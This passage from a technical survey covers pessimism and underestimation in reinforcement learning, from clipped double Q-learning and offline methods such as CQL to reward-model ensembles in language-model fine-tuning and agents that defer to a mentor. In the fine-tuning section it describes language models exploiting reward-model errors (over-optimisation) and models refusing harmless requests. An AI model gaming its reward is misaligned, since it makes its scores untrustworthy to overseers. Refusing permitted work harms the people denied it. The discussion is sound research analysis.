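and moving is worth 100. The errors are large enough to hide a gap of 0.26, so the learner picks staying only 62% of the time. The average over both choices is 100.16 again, and the estimate stays where it is. There are two more of these fixed points, at 101.16 and at the correct 110. The middle one acts as a threshold. Estimates above it tend to climb to 110, while those below it tend to sink back to 100.16.

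Ren and colleagues ran double Q-learning on this problem 1,000 times with bell-shaped errors. Favorable errors can push an estimate over the threshold, but nearly a third of the runs had not reached the best policy after 200,000 updates. Clipped double Q-learning also has several fixed points in a slightly modified version of the problem.

However, this example does not favour ordinary Q-learning. State s₁ has two equally good actions, so taking the maximum adds a third of a point to its estimated value at every update, and the estimate climbs to about 133. Moving there then looks almost as good as staying. With the original errors, ordinary Q-learning has only one fixed point, at which it chooses to stay about 60% of the time, whereas double Q-learning can reach the right answer.

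Ren and colleagues propose putting a floor under the target. They build a simplified table of the game from stored experience, calculate cautious values from it, and use the higher of the table's target and the network's. In the two-state problem, a floor of 100.5 was enough to free the agent. On Atari games, clipped double Q-learning alone hardly improved on double Q-learning, but adding the floor improved it significantly in most games. The networks' pessimism may have helped there by limiting the spread of errors from the table.

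### The better bias depends on the task

Fujimoto and colleagues tested TD3 with and without the minimum. The table shows average returns over ten training runs on four simulated robots.

| Robot | With the minimum | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |

Removing the minimum from TD3 cut its score on Ant by four-fifths but did not lower it on HalfCheetah. Adding the minimum to an algorithm without TD3's other changes raised the score on Ant from 564 to 3,819 but lowered it on HalfCheetah from 8,401 to 6,470.

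One reason for such differences is that unfamiliar actions lead to better rewards in some environments than in others. Overestimated values encourage the agent to try these actions, while underestimated values discourage it. Underestimation can therefore make the agent miss better rewards, but it also spares the agent unproductive exploration when unfamiliar actions lead only to falls and dead ends.

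Maxmin Q-learning (Lan et al., 2020) keeps N sets of estimates, takes the minimum for each action, and picks the action with the highest minimum. In the example with two actions worth 0, the average error is +0.5 for N = 1, −0.125 for N = 2 and −0.53 for N = 3. The designer can therefore adjust the bias to the task by choosing N, but only in steps, because N is a whole number.

*DROP* provides more evidence that the best level of optimism varies by task. It trained agents on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, each in two physics simulators. A fixed optimistic agent did well on the HalfCheetah with weak motors, where a learner can easily settle for standing still. Pessimistic and neutral agents did better on the Ant with strong motors, which tends to fall over. The proposed method trains nine value functions, from optimistic to pessimistic, and updates the policy with the median of their prediction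 errors. Only this mixture succeeded on all six tasks. But its number of value functions and range of optimism were tuned for task performance, while the fixed agents took the ends and the middle of that range, so a tuned fixed agent might have come closer to matching it.

### Is a pessimistic critic risk-averse?

Nauman and Cygan (2025) argue in *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic* that clipped double Q-learning makes an agent risk-averse toward errors in its own critics. The method uses the lower of two critics' estimates, which equals their average minus half the difference between them. For two numbers, that half-difference is the standard deviation, so greater disagreement lowers the value more relative to the average. Nauman and Cygan also consider an agent that treats the true value as a gamble over the possible critics and judges it by an exponential utility, the function behind entropic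 risk. For mild aversion, the resulting value is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance, as it was for returns, so this agent also lowers a value more when the critics disagree more.

The match is only approximate, because the minimum subtracts a standard deviation from the average, while the risk-sensitive approximation subtracts a multiple of the variance. If the critics predict 50 and 54, the average is 52 and the variance is 4, so β = −1 gives exactly the minimum, 50. If every reward is multiplied by 10, the minimum becomes 500, but the approximation gives 520 − 200 = 320, which is below both critics' predictions. The exact exponential formula gives 500.7 and would reach 500 only in the limit of infinite risk aversion. Clipped double Q-learning therefore behaves more like a worst-case criterion with two possible outcomes, the two critics' predictions.

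The derivation also assumes that the critics are right on average, but clipped double Q-learning exists because critics tend to overestimate values. If the true value is 50 and the critics predict 50 and 54, the minimum is accurate and the agent is not being pessimistic.

The most important difference is that more data should remove a critic's pessimism but not an objective's risk aversion. Suppose one action pays 0 or 100 with equal probability, and another always pays 45. Early in training, two critics might value the gamble at 35 and 60, so the agent uses the lower estimate and prefers the certain 45. After thousands of trials, both estimates should be close to 50, and the agent should take the gamble. Under CVaR at α = 0.1, which averages the worst 10% of outcomes, the gamble is worth 0 however many trials the agent sees.

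Nauman and Cygan (2023) themselves draw this distinction in *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents*, an earlier version of the same work. Their algorithm has an optimistic actor and a pessimistic one. They note that if the critics' disagreement vanished with enough data, the two actors would differ only in how much randomness they add to their actions.

In practice the critics may keep disagreeing, because an agent that stops taking the gamble at 35 gets no more data about it. Two critics that learn from the same experience and the same targets can also agree on a wrong value. Ren and colleagues point out that more samples or a larger network cannot eliminate errors that come from the training procedure itself. Correcting the estimate therefore requires data about the neglected action and training that makes good use of it.

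Some recent work deliberately uses a risk-averse objective to correct value estimates. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) uses a single critic that predicts a distribution, and it lowers values where the outcome is more random. This prevents overestimation without a second critic, but the best penalty strength varies between environments. More data would not remove the penalty, so designers who care only about the average return would have to check that the agent was not avoiding risky actions with higher average returns.

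### Fixed and adjustable pessimism

It is easy to make the strength of the pessimism adjustable:

value = average of the critics − k × half their difference

Setting k = 1 gives clipped double Q-learning, k = 0 gives the plain average, and a negative k gives an optimistic estimate. Two baselines in Nauman and Cygan's experiments adjust k during training. TOP switches between 0 and 1, while GPL starts at 0.5 and learns k from there.

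Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic keeps k fixed at 0.2 for learning and adjusts the optimism of a second actor, which only collects data. The disagreement between critics depends on the scale of the rewards and shrinks during training, so a fixed amount of optimism would gradually lose its effect. The algorithm therefore raises or lowers the optimism to keep the two actors a set distance apart.

Nauman and Cygan compared it with TD3, SAC, Optimistic Actor-Critic, TOP and GPL on 30 simulated movement and manipulation tasks, with ten training runs each. It matched the best baseline's final performance with 60% as many steps. They also trained versions of the algorithm with parts removed, using 15 of the tasks. The scores below are relative to the full version, at two rates of learning from stored experience.

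| Version | 2 updates per step | 16 updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fixed optimism | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| No adjustments at all | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Optimistic actor only | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The last row is good evidence for keeping optimism out of the learned policy. The second row shows that adjusting the optimism helped at the lower rate and made almost no difference at the higher one.

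These results do not show whether adjusting pessimism is better than fixing it at a well-chosen level. The best-performing algorithm fixes pessimism at a fifth of the level used by TD3 and SAC, and some of its advantage may come from that milder setting rather than the second actor. The ablations do not include a single-actor SAC agent with k = 0.2, which would have separated the two explanations.

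Other recent methods also make the bias adjustable. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) uses a single parameter to move it between overestimation and underestimation. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) adjusts it by changing how much data two value functions share, and warns that, contrary to the usual view, underestimation can slow learning more than overestimation does. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) gives the actor and the critic separate settings. In all three, the designer still has to find good settings for each task. *ADDQ* (2025) instead mixes ordinary and double Q-learning updates according to local uncertainty, so that the correction is stronger where it is needed.

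An adaptive rule driven by disagreement between critics misses any error the critics share. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) tested this signal on a puzzle task, using 128 state-action pairs from held-out data. It replaced the recorded actions with increasingly random ones, in six stages, and compared the critics' errors with their disagreement. The rank correlation was 0.943. Six points with one neighbouring pair out of order give exactly this figure, so the correlation was probably calculated across the six stages and not across individual actions. The result suggests that disagreement rises as actions become less familiar, but an adaptive rule also needs a signal that identifies which estimates are wrong, and in which direction.

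### Checking estimates against returns

Most of these papers judge an algorithm by its reward curve, which shows the average return during training. If reducing pessimism alone raises the curve, the original setting was too pessimistic for that task and amount of training. A single low curve is much weaker evidence of excessive pessimism, since a small network or a poor step size could also cause it. High returns also don't prove that the value estimates are accurate, because an agent can underestimate every action's value by 25 and still choose well.

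We cannot compare reward curves directly with the critic's predictions, because the curves usually add up rewards without discounting, while critics predict discounted returns. An agent that earns 5 per step for 1,000 steps scores 5,000, but with γ = 0.99 an accurate critic would predict about 500 at the start.

Properly checking a critic for underestimation requires running the agent from a sample of states and comparing its average discounted return with the critic's average prediction. Fujimoto and colleagues averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and the returns over 1,000 episodes. For algorithms such as SAC, which also reward randomness in the agent's actions, the returns must include that bonus if the critic's predictions do.

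The measure used to compare value estimates with returns can also hide underestimation. Nauman and Cygan divide the absolute value of the estimate by the absolute value of the return, which they acknowledge is an imperfect measure of overestimation. If the true return is 50 and the critic predicts −50, the ratio is 1, as if the estimate were exact. If both are negative, a ratio above 1 means underestimation. The signed difference, estimate minus return, avoids both problems, but large errors can cancel out in its average, so the experimenter should also report how the errors vary between states.

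The usual check covers only the actions the agent already prefers, so the experimenter also has to force the agent to take some actions it avoids, as in the corridor test. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching* does this in its puzzle test, averaging 64 runs for each forced action.

Even forcing the agent to take an action can fail to reveal a problem, because the agent then returns to its old policy. In the two-state problem, the stuck learner estimates the value of staying as 100.26. If the experimenter makes it stay once and it then goes back to staying 62% of the time, its average return is also 100.26, so the estimate passes the check even though staying every time would earn 110. To detect this gap, the experimenter needs to compare the learner's policy with a better one, such as one written by hand or learned with a different level of pessimism.

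## Pessimism when learning from fixed data

Offline reinforcement learning allows no new trials, so an agent cannot check its estimates for actions it avoids. It learns from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, and finishes training before it acts. In the university lecture *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jamieson gives the usual reasons for this restriction: exploration could injure a patient or damage a robot, or the environment that produced the data may no longer exist.

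### Errors that no trial corrects

An online agent that overrates an action tries it, gets less than it predicted and lowers its estimate. Offline, the estimate stays too high.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a case of this kind. One action always gives a reward of 0.5, and every other action gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the data contains 1,000 trials of the first action and one trial each of ten others, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten gave 1 on its only trial. A learner that picks the action with the highest average reward then chooses one with an expected reward of 0.25, and it gets no further data that would reveal the mistake.

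In longer tasks, such errors compound. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared predicted and true values on three datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A good hopper earns roughly 3 points per step, so its true value is about 300 at γ = 0.99. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates, which is often too pessimistic online, still left predictions between 3.7 million and 26 trillion too high. With the lowest of twenty critics' estimates, the smallest error was about 2,500.

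### The lower-confidence-bound rule

The safety margin of 4/√n in the first section's example was arbitrary, but Hoeffding's inequality supplies one with a known error probability. If n independent rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is off by more than b is at most 2 exp(−2nb²). With two actions and a total error probability of δ, each action gets δ/2, and solving for b gives

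b = √( log(4/δ) / 2n )

The learner then picks the action with the highest average minus b, which is called its lower confidence bound. With δ = 0.05, a log with very unequal counts might look like this:

| Action | Trials | Average | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.047 | 0.553 |
| B | 10 | 0.80 | 0.468 | 0.332 |

The learner chooses A. If B kept its average of 0.80, it would need 36 trials to be chosen.

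If both averages are within their margins of the true values, the rule's loss is at most twice the margin of the best action, however little the learner knows about the others. This is because the chosen action is worth at least its lower bound, which is at least the best action's lower bound, and that is at most two margins below the best action's true value. For a learner that simply picks the highest average, the limit also includes the margin of the action it picks, an action it may have seen only once. In the table, the rule guarantees a loss of at most 0.09 if A is truly best. If B is best, the limit is 0.94, which is almost no guarantee.

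*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) extends the rule to sequences of decisions. Its method, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the last step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average of V(s′) in the data − b(s, a)

Online learners often add a bonus for unfamiliar actions to encourage exploration, whereas this method subtracts it. Jamieson proves that the total loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the optimal policy's path. The data therefore need to cover only what the optimal policy would do.

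The margins in the proof are large, however. For example, a ten-step task might have a grid of 48 cells, four moves and rewards between 0 and 1. With 1,000 records of every move at every step, Jamieson's formula gives a margin of about 0.8 per step at 95% confidence. A path worth 10 would then have an estimated value of about 2. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would take about 250,000 records of each move on the best path, and the requirement grows with the fourth power of the number of steps.

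### Coverage, and too large a margin

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with a number C*, the largest ratio of how often the optimal policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. It equals 1 when an optimal expert produced all the data. For a single decision, it is 1 divided by the best action's share of the data, so a share of 10% gives C* = 10. The loss from the lower-confidence-bound rule shrinks in proportion to √(C*/N), where N is the number of records. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better in the worst case when C* is at least 2. If the data never contain an action that the optimal policy needs, C* is infinite and the guarantee disappears. In single decisions, however, the rule still does nearly as well as any action the data cover well.

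When the best action makes up more than half of the log, the even simpler rule of picking the most common action does better. If the best action's share is two-thirds, this rule's expected loss with only 100 records is below 0.3% of the reward range. The lower-confidence-bound rule becomes this rule as the margin grows, because differences in counts eventually outweigh any difference in averages.

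That limit is the form over-pessimism takes here. Suppose B had 500 trials in the table above, still with an average of 0.80. With the ordinary margins, the learner would easily select B. If a designer made all margins more than about ten times as large, the learner would copy whoever produced the log and choose A, although 500 trials leave almost no doubt that B is better.

### How Conservative Q-learning works

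Counting trials is impractical when a neural network has to judge states that never occur twice. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, instead changes what the network learns. For each recorded state, action, reward and next state, it does the following:

1. It computes the usual target, the reward plus the discounted value of the action the current policy would take next.
2. It moves the estimate for the recorded action toward that target.
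3. It lowers the estimates of the actions the policy favours in that state.
4. It raises the estimate of the recorded action.

In one formula, the network minimises

½ (Q − target)² + α (average Q under the policy − average Q under the data)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A common version replaces the policy's average with a smooth maximum over all actions, so the highest estimates get pushed down hardest.

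With a table instead of a network, we can solve for the result. If the policy chooses an action with probability π and the action's share of the data in that state is d, the estimate settles at

target − α (π/d − 1)

Suppose action A makes up 90% of the data and has a target of 10, B makes up 10% and has a target of 12, and the policy currently chooses each half the time. With α = 1, the estimate for A rises to 10.44 and the estimate for B drops to 8. The policy's true average value is 11, but the estimated average is 9.22. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, this average is a lower bound on the policy's true value, even though individual estimates, such as the one for A, may be too high. An earlier form of the penalty leaves out the fourth step, so it lowers every estimate, and the average here would be 8.22.

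The shortfall accumulates over time. If every state in an endless task resembled this one, the 1.78 points would add up to 178 with γ = 0.99.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that CQL in effect maximises the return in the data minus a penalty for departing from the data's policy. In the example, treated as a single decision, the best policy under that criterion chooses B with probability

0.1 + 0.09/α

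up to a maximum of 1. At α = 0.1 the agent always chooses B. At α = 1 it does so 19% of the time, and at α = 10 only 10.9%, hardly more often than the data do. Unlike the Hoeffding margin, this penalty depends on B's share of the data, so a million more records in the same proportions would not change it. The α needed for the lower bound does shrink as data accumulate, but the designer or an automatic tuning rule has to reduce it.

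### Values far below the truth

CQL's results were strong. The table gives some of the scores Kumar and colleagues reported on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

| Dataset | Copying the data | Best earlier offline method | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert | 109.0 | 110.3 | 109.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 29.0 | 47.6 | 58.0 |
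| Hopper, random and expert mixed | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Walker2d, random | 1.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Walker2d, random and expert mixed | 0.7 | 2.7 | 91.1 |

On the datasets that mixed expert and random behavior, CQL clearly did more than imitate the data. An agent that imitates the whole mixture acts partly at random, whereas CQL picked out the expert behavior.

CQL's value estimates were nonetheless low. On the three Hopper datasets where taking the lower of two critics' estimates had overestimated by millions, CQL's predictions were 7, 11 and 43 points below the true values. Without the fourth step, they were 157, 23 and 151 points below. The 2020 tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes this simpler penalty as prone to "excessive underestimation".

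The agent still scored 111.0 on that dataset despite an underestimate of 43, so the low values had left the ranking of actions mostly intact. Other comparisons provide evidence of harm. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), CQL's performance on two tasks fell as the share of random data rose. The formula above suggests why. If the expert's action makes up half of the data in a state, the estimated value of a policy that always chooses it falls by α. At a share of 10% it falls by 9α, and at 1% by 99α. But a larger random share may also have meant fewer expert examples, which would hurt even a learner with no pessimism.

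Pessimism does the clearest harm when an agent trained offline goes on to learn from new trials. Suppose its policy is worth 80 but CQL has estimated the value at 20. The agent tries a bad action, observes a return of 40, and corrects its estimate for that action before correcting the one for its policy. The bad action then looks twice as good as the old policy, so the agent switches to it and loses what it had learned. *Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2024) describes the same unlearning during fine-tuning.

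### Calibrated and milder penalties

*Cal-QL* (2023) addresses the unlearning by computing the value of a reference policy and no longer pushing the agent's estimate down once that estimate is at or below the reference value. If the reference policy is worth 60 in the example, the estimate for the old policy stays near 60, and a bad action worth 40 no longer looks better. *Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* adopted this calibration and added two precautions. It kept the policy unchanged for the first 200 new episodes, and it initially took half of each training batch from the old data, then reduced that share to zero over 3,000 episodes.

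Other methods weaken the pessimism during offline training itself. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assigns constructed targets to actions missing from the data instead of simply lowering their estimates. It reports large gains over earlier methods on many non-expert datasets and comparable scores on expert ones, which fits the idea that strong pessimism does the most harm when the data are poor. The method still requires tuning a weight, for which values from 0.7 to just under 1 usually worked. In *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Chen (2025) add to the target a term for imitating the data, and they also report better results than earlier methods.

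Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, criticise many of CQL's successors for needing extra networks or an estimate of the policy that produced the data. Their method keeps CQL's penalty but replaces the one-step target with one that follows the recorded rewards over many steps. Without the penalty, its estimates approach the value of a mixed policy, which follows the policy that produced the data with probability λ and the agent's policy otherwise. The estimates depend less on guesses about untried actions, so a mild penalty is enough. They also converge faster. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, each round of exact updates removes at least 9% of the remaining error, compared with 1% for one-step targets.

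Kim and Oh report that their method consistently outperforms one-step methods on D4RL, is not very sensitive to α, and shows no initial drop in performance when training continues online. CQL is very sensitive to α. These comparisons are good evidence that CQL's usual penalty is too strong for many datasets, although each successor to CQL also changes things other than the penalty's strength. Kim and Oh's method can also copy the data's policy, because a λ close to 1 ties its estimates to that policy.

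A designer may want a risk-averse objective as well as a margin of safety for scarce data. Moghimi and Ku (*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, 2025) point out that most earlier risk-averse offline methods apply a fixed risk measure at every step, which can make them overly conservative. They instead apply a risk measure to the return of the whole episode, using a weighted average of outcomes ranked from worst to best. One option mixes CVaR with the plain average, so that good outcomes still count. They report better risk-adjusted results than existing methods.

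### Safe behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism about unfamiliar states can protect an agent even when its rewards are wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. Many agents trained on these datasets still performed well, and some beat agents trained on the true rewards.

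Their explanation has two parts. First, a pessimistic learner gives low values to states outside the data, so it tends to choose actions that keep it among recorded states for a long time. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct. Second, in many datasets, staying among recorded states also means doing well. For example, a recording of a walking robot ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings come from robots that stayed upright. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves almost as if it were forbidden to leave the data. They also prove that it does nearly as well as possible if every policy that stays within the data and scores well on the recorded rewards is a good one.

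The table shows for how many steps (at most 1,000) two algorithms kept simulated robots from falling. ATAC has been proven to be pessimistic in the way the theory requires. When Li and colleagues changed the rewards, they also deleted the recorded falls, so the middle column shows results with the falls deleted but the true rewards kept.

| Dataset (average length of recordings) | Algorithm | True rewards | True rewards, falls deleted | Reversed rewards, falls deleted |
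|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random (22) | ATAC | 79 | 567 | 959 |
| | CQL | 48 | 17 | 6 |
| Hopper, medium (457) | ATAC | 808 | 840 | 998 |
| | CQL | 851 | 504 | 962 |
| Hopper, expert (973) | ATAC | 999 | 1,000 | 999 |
| | CQL | 907 | 18 | 603 |
| Walker2d, medium (840) | ATAC | 977 | 990 | 1,000 |
| | CQL | 991 | 130 | 322 |

In the first row, the recorded robots fell after 22 steps on average, and the reversed rewards penalised every step spent upright, yet ATAC kept the hopper up for 959 steps. Much of the improvement came from deleting the falls, which alone raised the figure from 79 to 567 steps.

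CQL often failed with the wrong rewards, but the middle column shows that it failed about as badly with the right ones once the falls were removed. Li and colleagues suggest that its training became unstable without recorded endings. CQL's low figures are therefore weak evidence about how it responds to wrong rewards.

For every dataset and type of reward, the researchers also chose the strength of pessimism that scored best on the true task, which is help that a designer with wrong rewards would not have.

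This protection disappears when an agent can stay close to the data and still do badly. In HalfCheetah, a robot task whose episodes never end early, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, and agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than agents that copied the data. Datasets collected from several different policies also offer many ways to stay among recorded states, some of them poor, and wrong rewards usually lowered performance on these datasets.

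Li and colleagues then used the effect deliberately. They deleted every unsafe step from a set of robot-navigation data and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. On one pushing task, ATAC had a safety cost of 0.51, compared with 0.86 for the best specialised safe method, but it earned less reward (0.18 against 0.33). On a circling task, ATAC's safety cost was 4.45, compared with 1.05 for the best specialised safe method. Deleting unsafe examples can replace an explicit penalty in some tasks, but someone has to recognise the unsafe steps and check the result.

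### Copying the data or stepping off the cliff

Falling takes an agent outside the data only if the data contain no falls. If they do contain falls, recorded as endings with nothing after them, the problem Kobayashi pointed out returns, because a penalty at every step makes falling at once look best. Li and colleagues deleted the falls to prevent this, since otherwise an agent "can stay within support by falling".

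An over-pessimistic offline agent therefore usually repeats the behavior in its data. If the data come from careful drivers, the agent drives carefully and loses only the chance to improve on them. If a hospital gave an inferior treatment to 90% of its patients, the agent keeps recommending it, even when the other 10% of the records show that an alternative works better. Li and colleagues warn that social biases in data may persist in the same way, and that changing the rewards may not remove them.

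The agent in the corridor beside the cliff behaved differently because β-pessimistic Q-learning lowered the value of walking but not the value of stepping off. Offline pessimism instead lowers the value of whatever is unfamiliar in the data. If the log contains only successful walks, stepping off is unfamiliar, so more pessimism makes the agent less likely to try it.

The cliff problem can return when the log contains many falls. Suppose the log contains both actions equally often in every cell, so that each has the same margin b. Seven moves from the goal, walking has an estimated value of −7 − 7b because the agent subtracts the margin at every move. Stepping off has an estimated value of −100 − b because the agent subtracts the margin only once. The agent therefore steps off once b exceeds 15.5. More records would help this agent by shrinking b, but they could not help the β-pessimistic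 agent. Designers can also remove the falls from the log or give them a value below anything the walk could produce.

### Pessimism in training language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. The language model learns to write high-scoring answers, so it tends to find ones that the reward model overrates. If training continues too long, scores can keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation. This is the same problem that offline learners face, because the reward model's errors remain unless people judge the new answers.

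A pessimistic reward estimate applies the lower-confidence-bound idea to reward models. The developer trains several and uses their lowest score, or their average minus a multiple of their disagreement. For example, three models might score a familiar answer 5.8, 6.0 and 6.2, and a strange one 3, 8 and 9. The strange answer has the higher average, 6.7 against 6.0, but the familiar one has the higher minimum, 5.8 against 3. As with critics, this method does not protect against a mistake that all the models share, such as scoring long answers too highly. It would also reject the strange answer even if that answer were excellent.

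Most fine-tuning methods also penalise the model for departing from a reference model, usually the version before this stage of training. With a penalty of strength β on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward/β)

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and B 10%, with rewards of 1 and 2. At β = 0.1, the trained model almost always gives B. It gives B 23% of the time at β = 1 and only 10.9% at β = 10. So too strong a penalty makes a language model copy its reference, just as too large an α makes CQL copy its data.

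Risk-averse fine-tuning changes the objective instead. One such method, RA-RLHF, applies a static risk measure to the rewards of whole answers, which gives the worst answers more weight than their frequency alone would.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, apply risk aversion at the level of tokens, the words or word fragments that a model generates one at a time. Their method, Ra-DPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO takes a fixed set of answer pairs and makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the reference model, than the other one. If u is the model's current margin in favour of the preferred answer, DPO minimises −log σ(u), where σ is the logistic function. Ra-DPO minimises

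−log σ(u − δ)

The term δ compares how far the model has drifted from its reference along the two answers. At each token, the method takes the difference in log-probability between the model and the reference and applies a risk measure such as CVaR instead of the average. It then adds up the results over each answer.

The "risk" is therefore drift from the reference model, not the chance of a harmful answer. The aversion is also mild, with Zhang and colleagues setting the CVaR level between 0.95 and 0.99 in the tests on film reviews. Because the training loss follows answers already in the dataset, it can raise a probability by at most about 5% at each token. A nested measure at 0.95 could multiply the probability of a bad sequence by about 169 if it compounded over 100 random tokens.

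Zhang and colleagues tested Ra-DPO on GPT-2 Large and on Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, all very small by current standards. It generally drifted less than the risk-neutral methods and ranked the preferred answer first at least as often. In a test of general instructions, its two versions had length-controlled win rates of 53.9% and 55.7%, compared with 53.0% for the best risk-neutral method and 44.7% for DPO. These win rates deserve little weight because the paper names an early GPT-4 model as the opponent in one place and a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model as the basis of the evaluation in another. If the opponent was GPT-4, a capable judge is unlikely to have preferred such small models half the time.

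None of these measures counts the good answers a model gives up because of its caution. A refusal rate alone would not either, since a model may refuse harmless requests because its training examples or rewards favoured refusing. To attribute refusals to over-pessimism, an experimenter would have to keep the training data fixed, vary only the margin or the risk level, and count both the harmful answers prevented and the useful ones lost.

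## Pessimistic agents with a safe fallback

Pessimism lowers the value an agent assigns to options it is unsure about, so the agent chooses one it is more certain of. In offline reinforcement learning, that was usually the behaviour in the data, and in the corridor example it was the cliff. Several researchers argue that even strong pessimism can be safe if designers give the agent a better fallback, such as a person who can take over.

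### A mentor in place of a cliff edge

Seven moves from the goal, the corridor agent with β = 0.5 chose a fall worth −100 because it valued walking at −100.4 instead of −7. Suppose the designers add a button in that cell that calls a guide, who leads the agent to the goal for a total return of −12. The agent makes no more choices after pressing the button, so pessimism about its later choices does not affect the estimate. After a few tries, it values the button at about −12.

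The agent now presses the button. Its estimate for walking is as wrong as before, but the error reduces its return by 5 points instead of 93. More pessimism would not increase this loss, because the agent either walks and gets −7 or calls and gets −12. A good fallback limits the loss from over-pessimism to the difference in return between the best action and the fallback.

This works only if the agent values the fallback correctly. If the guide led one agent in ten straight over the edge, calling the guide would return about −21 on average, but an agent that had seen only successful calls would still expect −12.

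### Cohen and Hutter's agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent designed around such a fallback. The agent starts with a countable set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow any history of actions, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. The models can depend on the whole past, so the environment need not be a Markov decision process. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent scales its discounted returns to the same range.

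At each step, the agent collects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. (This β is unrelated to the earlier parameters of that name.) It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over those models, as in the set-of-models criterion defined earlier. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic because the set then includes less probable models.

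| Model | Probability | Value of familiar plan | Value of new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0 |

At β = 0.95, the set contains only A and B, so the new plan's worst case is 0.7 and the agent adopts the plan. At β = 0.99, the set also contains C, so the agent keeps the familiar plan, even though the new one averages 0.87.

An agent this cautious would explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe. The agent also keeps a set of hypotheses about how the mentor behaves. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value X of letting that mentor act in that world. It compares X with its own worst-case value Y and defers to the mentor if

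X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

where Z is a positive random number. With Y = 0.6, X = 0.8 and Z spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent defers 10% of the time.

The condition Y = 0 covers the case where the corridor agent stepped off the cliff. When every plan might lead to disaster, Cohen and Hutter's agent hands over control. Its rewards also cannot fall below 0, so no plan can look worse than a disaster that gives a reward of 0 forever.

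### What the theorems guarantee

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory, a high enough β makes the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it as small as the designers want. Otherwise, either the mentor causes it first or it never happens. The designers do not have to define the event or even think of it. They only have to assume that the agent's set of models includes the true environment and every other model within the same computing limits.

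The proof uses a model that matches the true environment until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Until the event, the two make the same predictions, so no observation can favor the true environment over the model. If β is high enough to keep the model in the set, any action that triggers the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then chooses another action or defers.

If w is the model's initial probability, the chance that the agent ever causes the event first is at most (1 − β)/w. If w is one in a million, guaranteeing that this chance is at most 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. Designers cannot calculate w for a real environment, but Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act for a long time first could considerably raise the probability of the true environment.

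The performance theorem also assumes that the mentor's actual policy is among the agent's hypotheses and that real rewards always exceed some fixed positive amount. Then, with probability 1, the agent's policy is in the long run at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring tends to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half the time, whatever its β.

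The theorem doesn't bound how long any of this takes. It also compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's present position, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent that has already ruined its prospects can match that mentor perfectly, because the mentor could do no better from there. They instead compare the agent with a mentor who started where the agent did, and prove that both the average shortfall and how often the agent asks for help can tend to zero. Their main extra assumption is that advice for one situation remains nearly right in similar ones.

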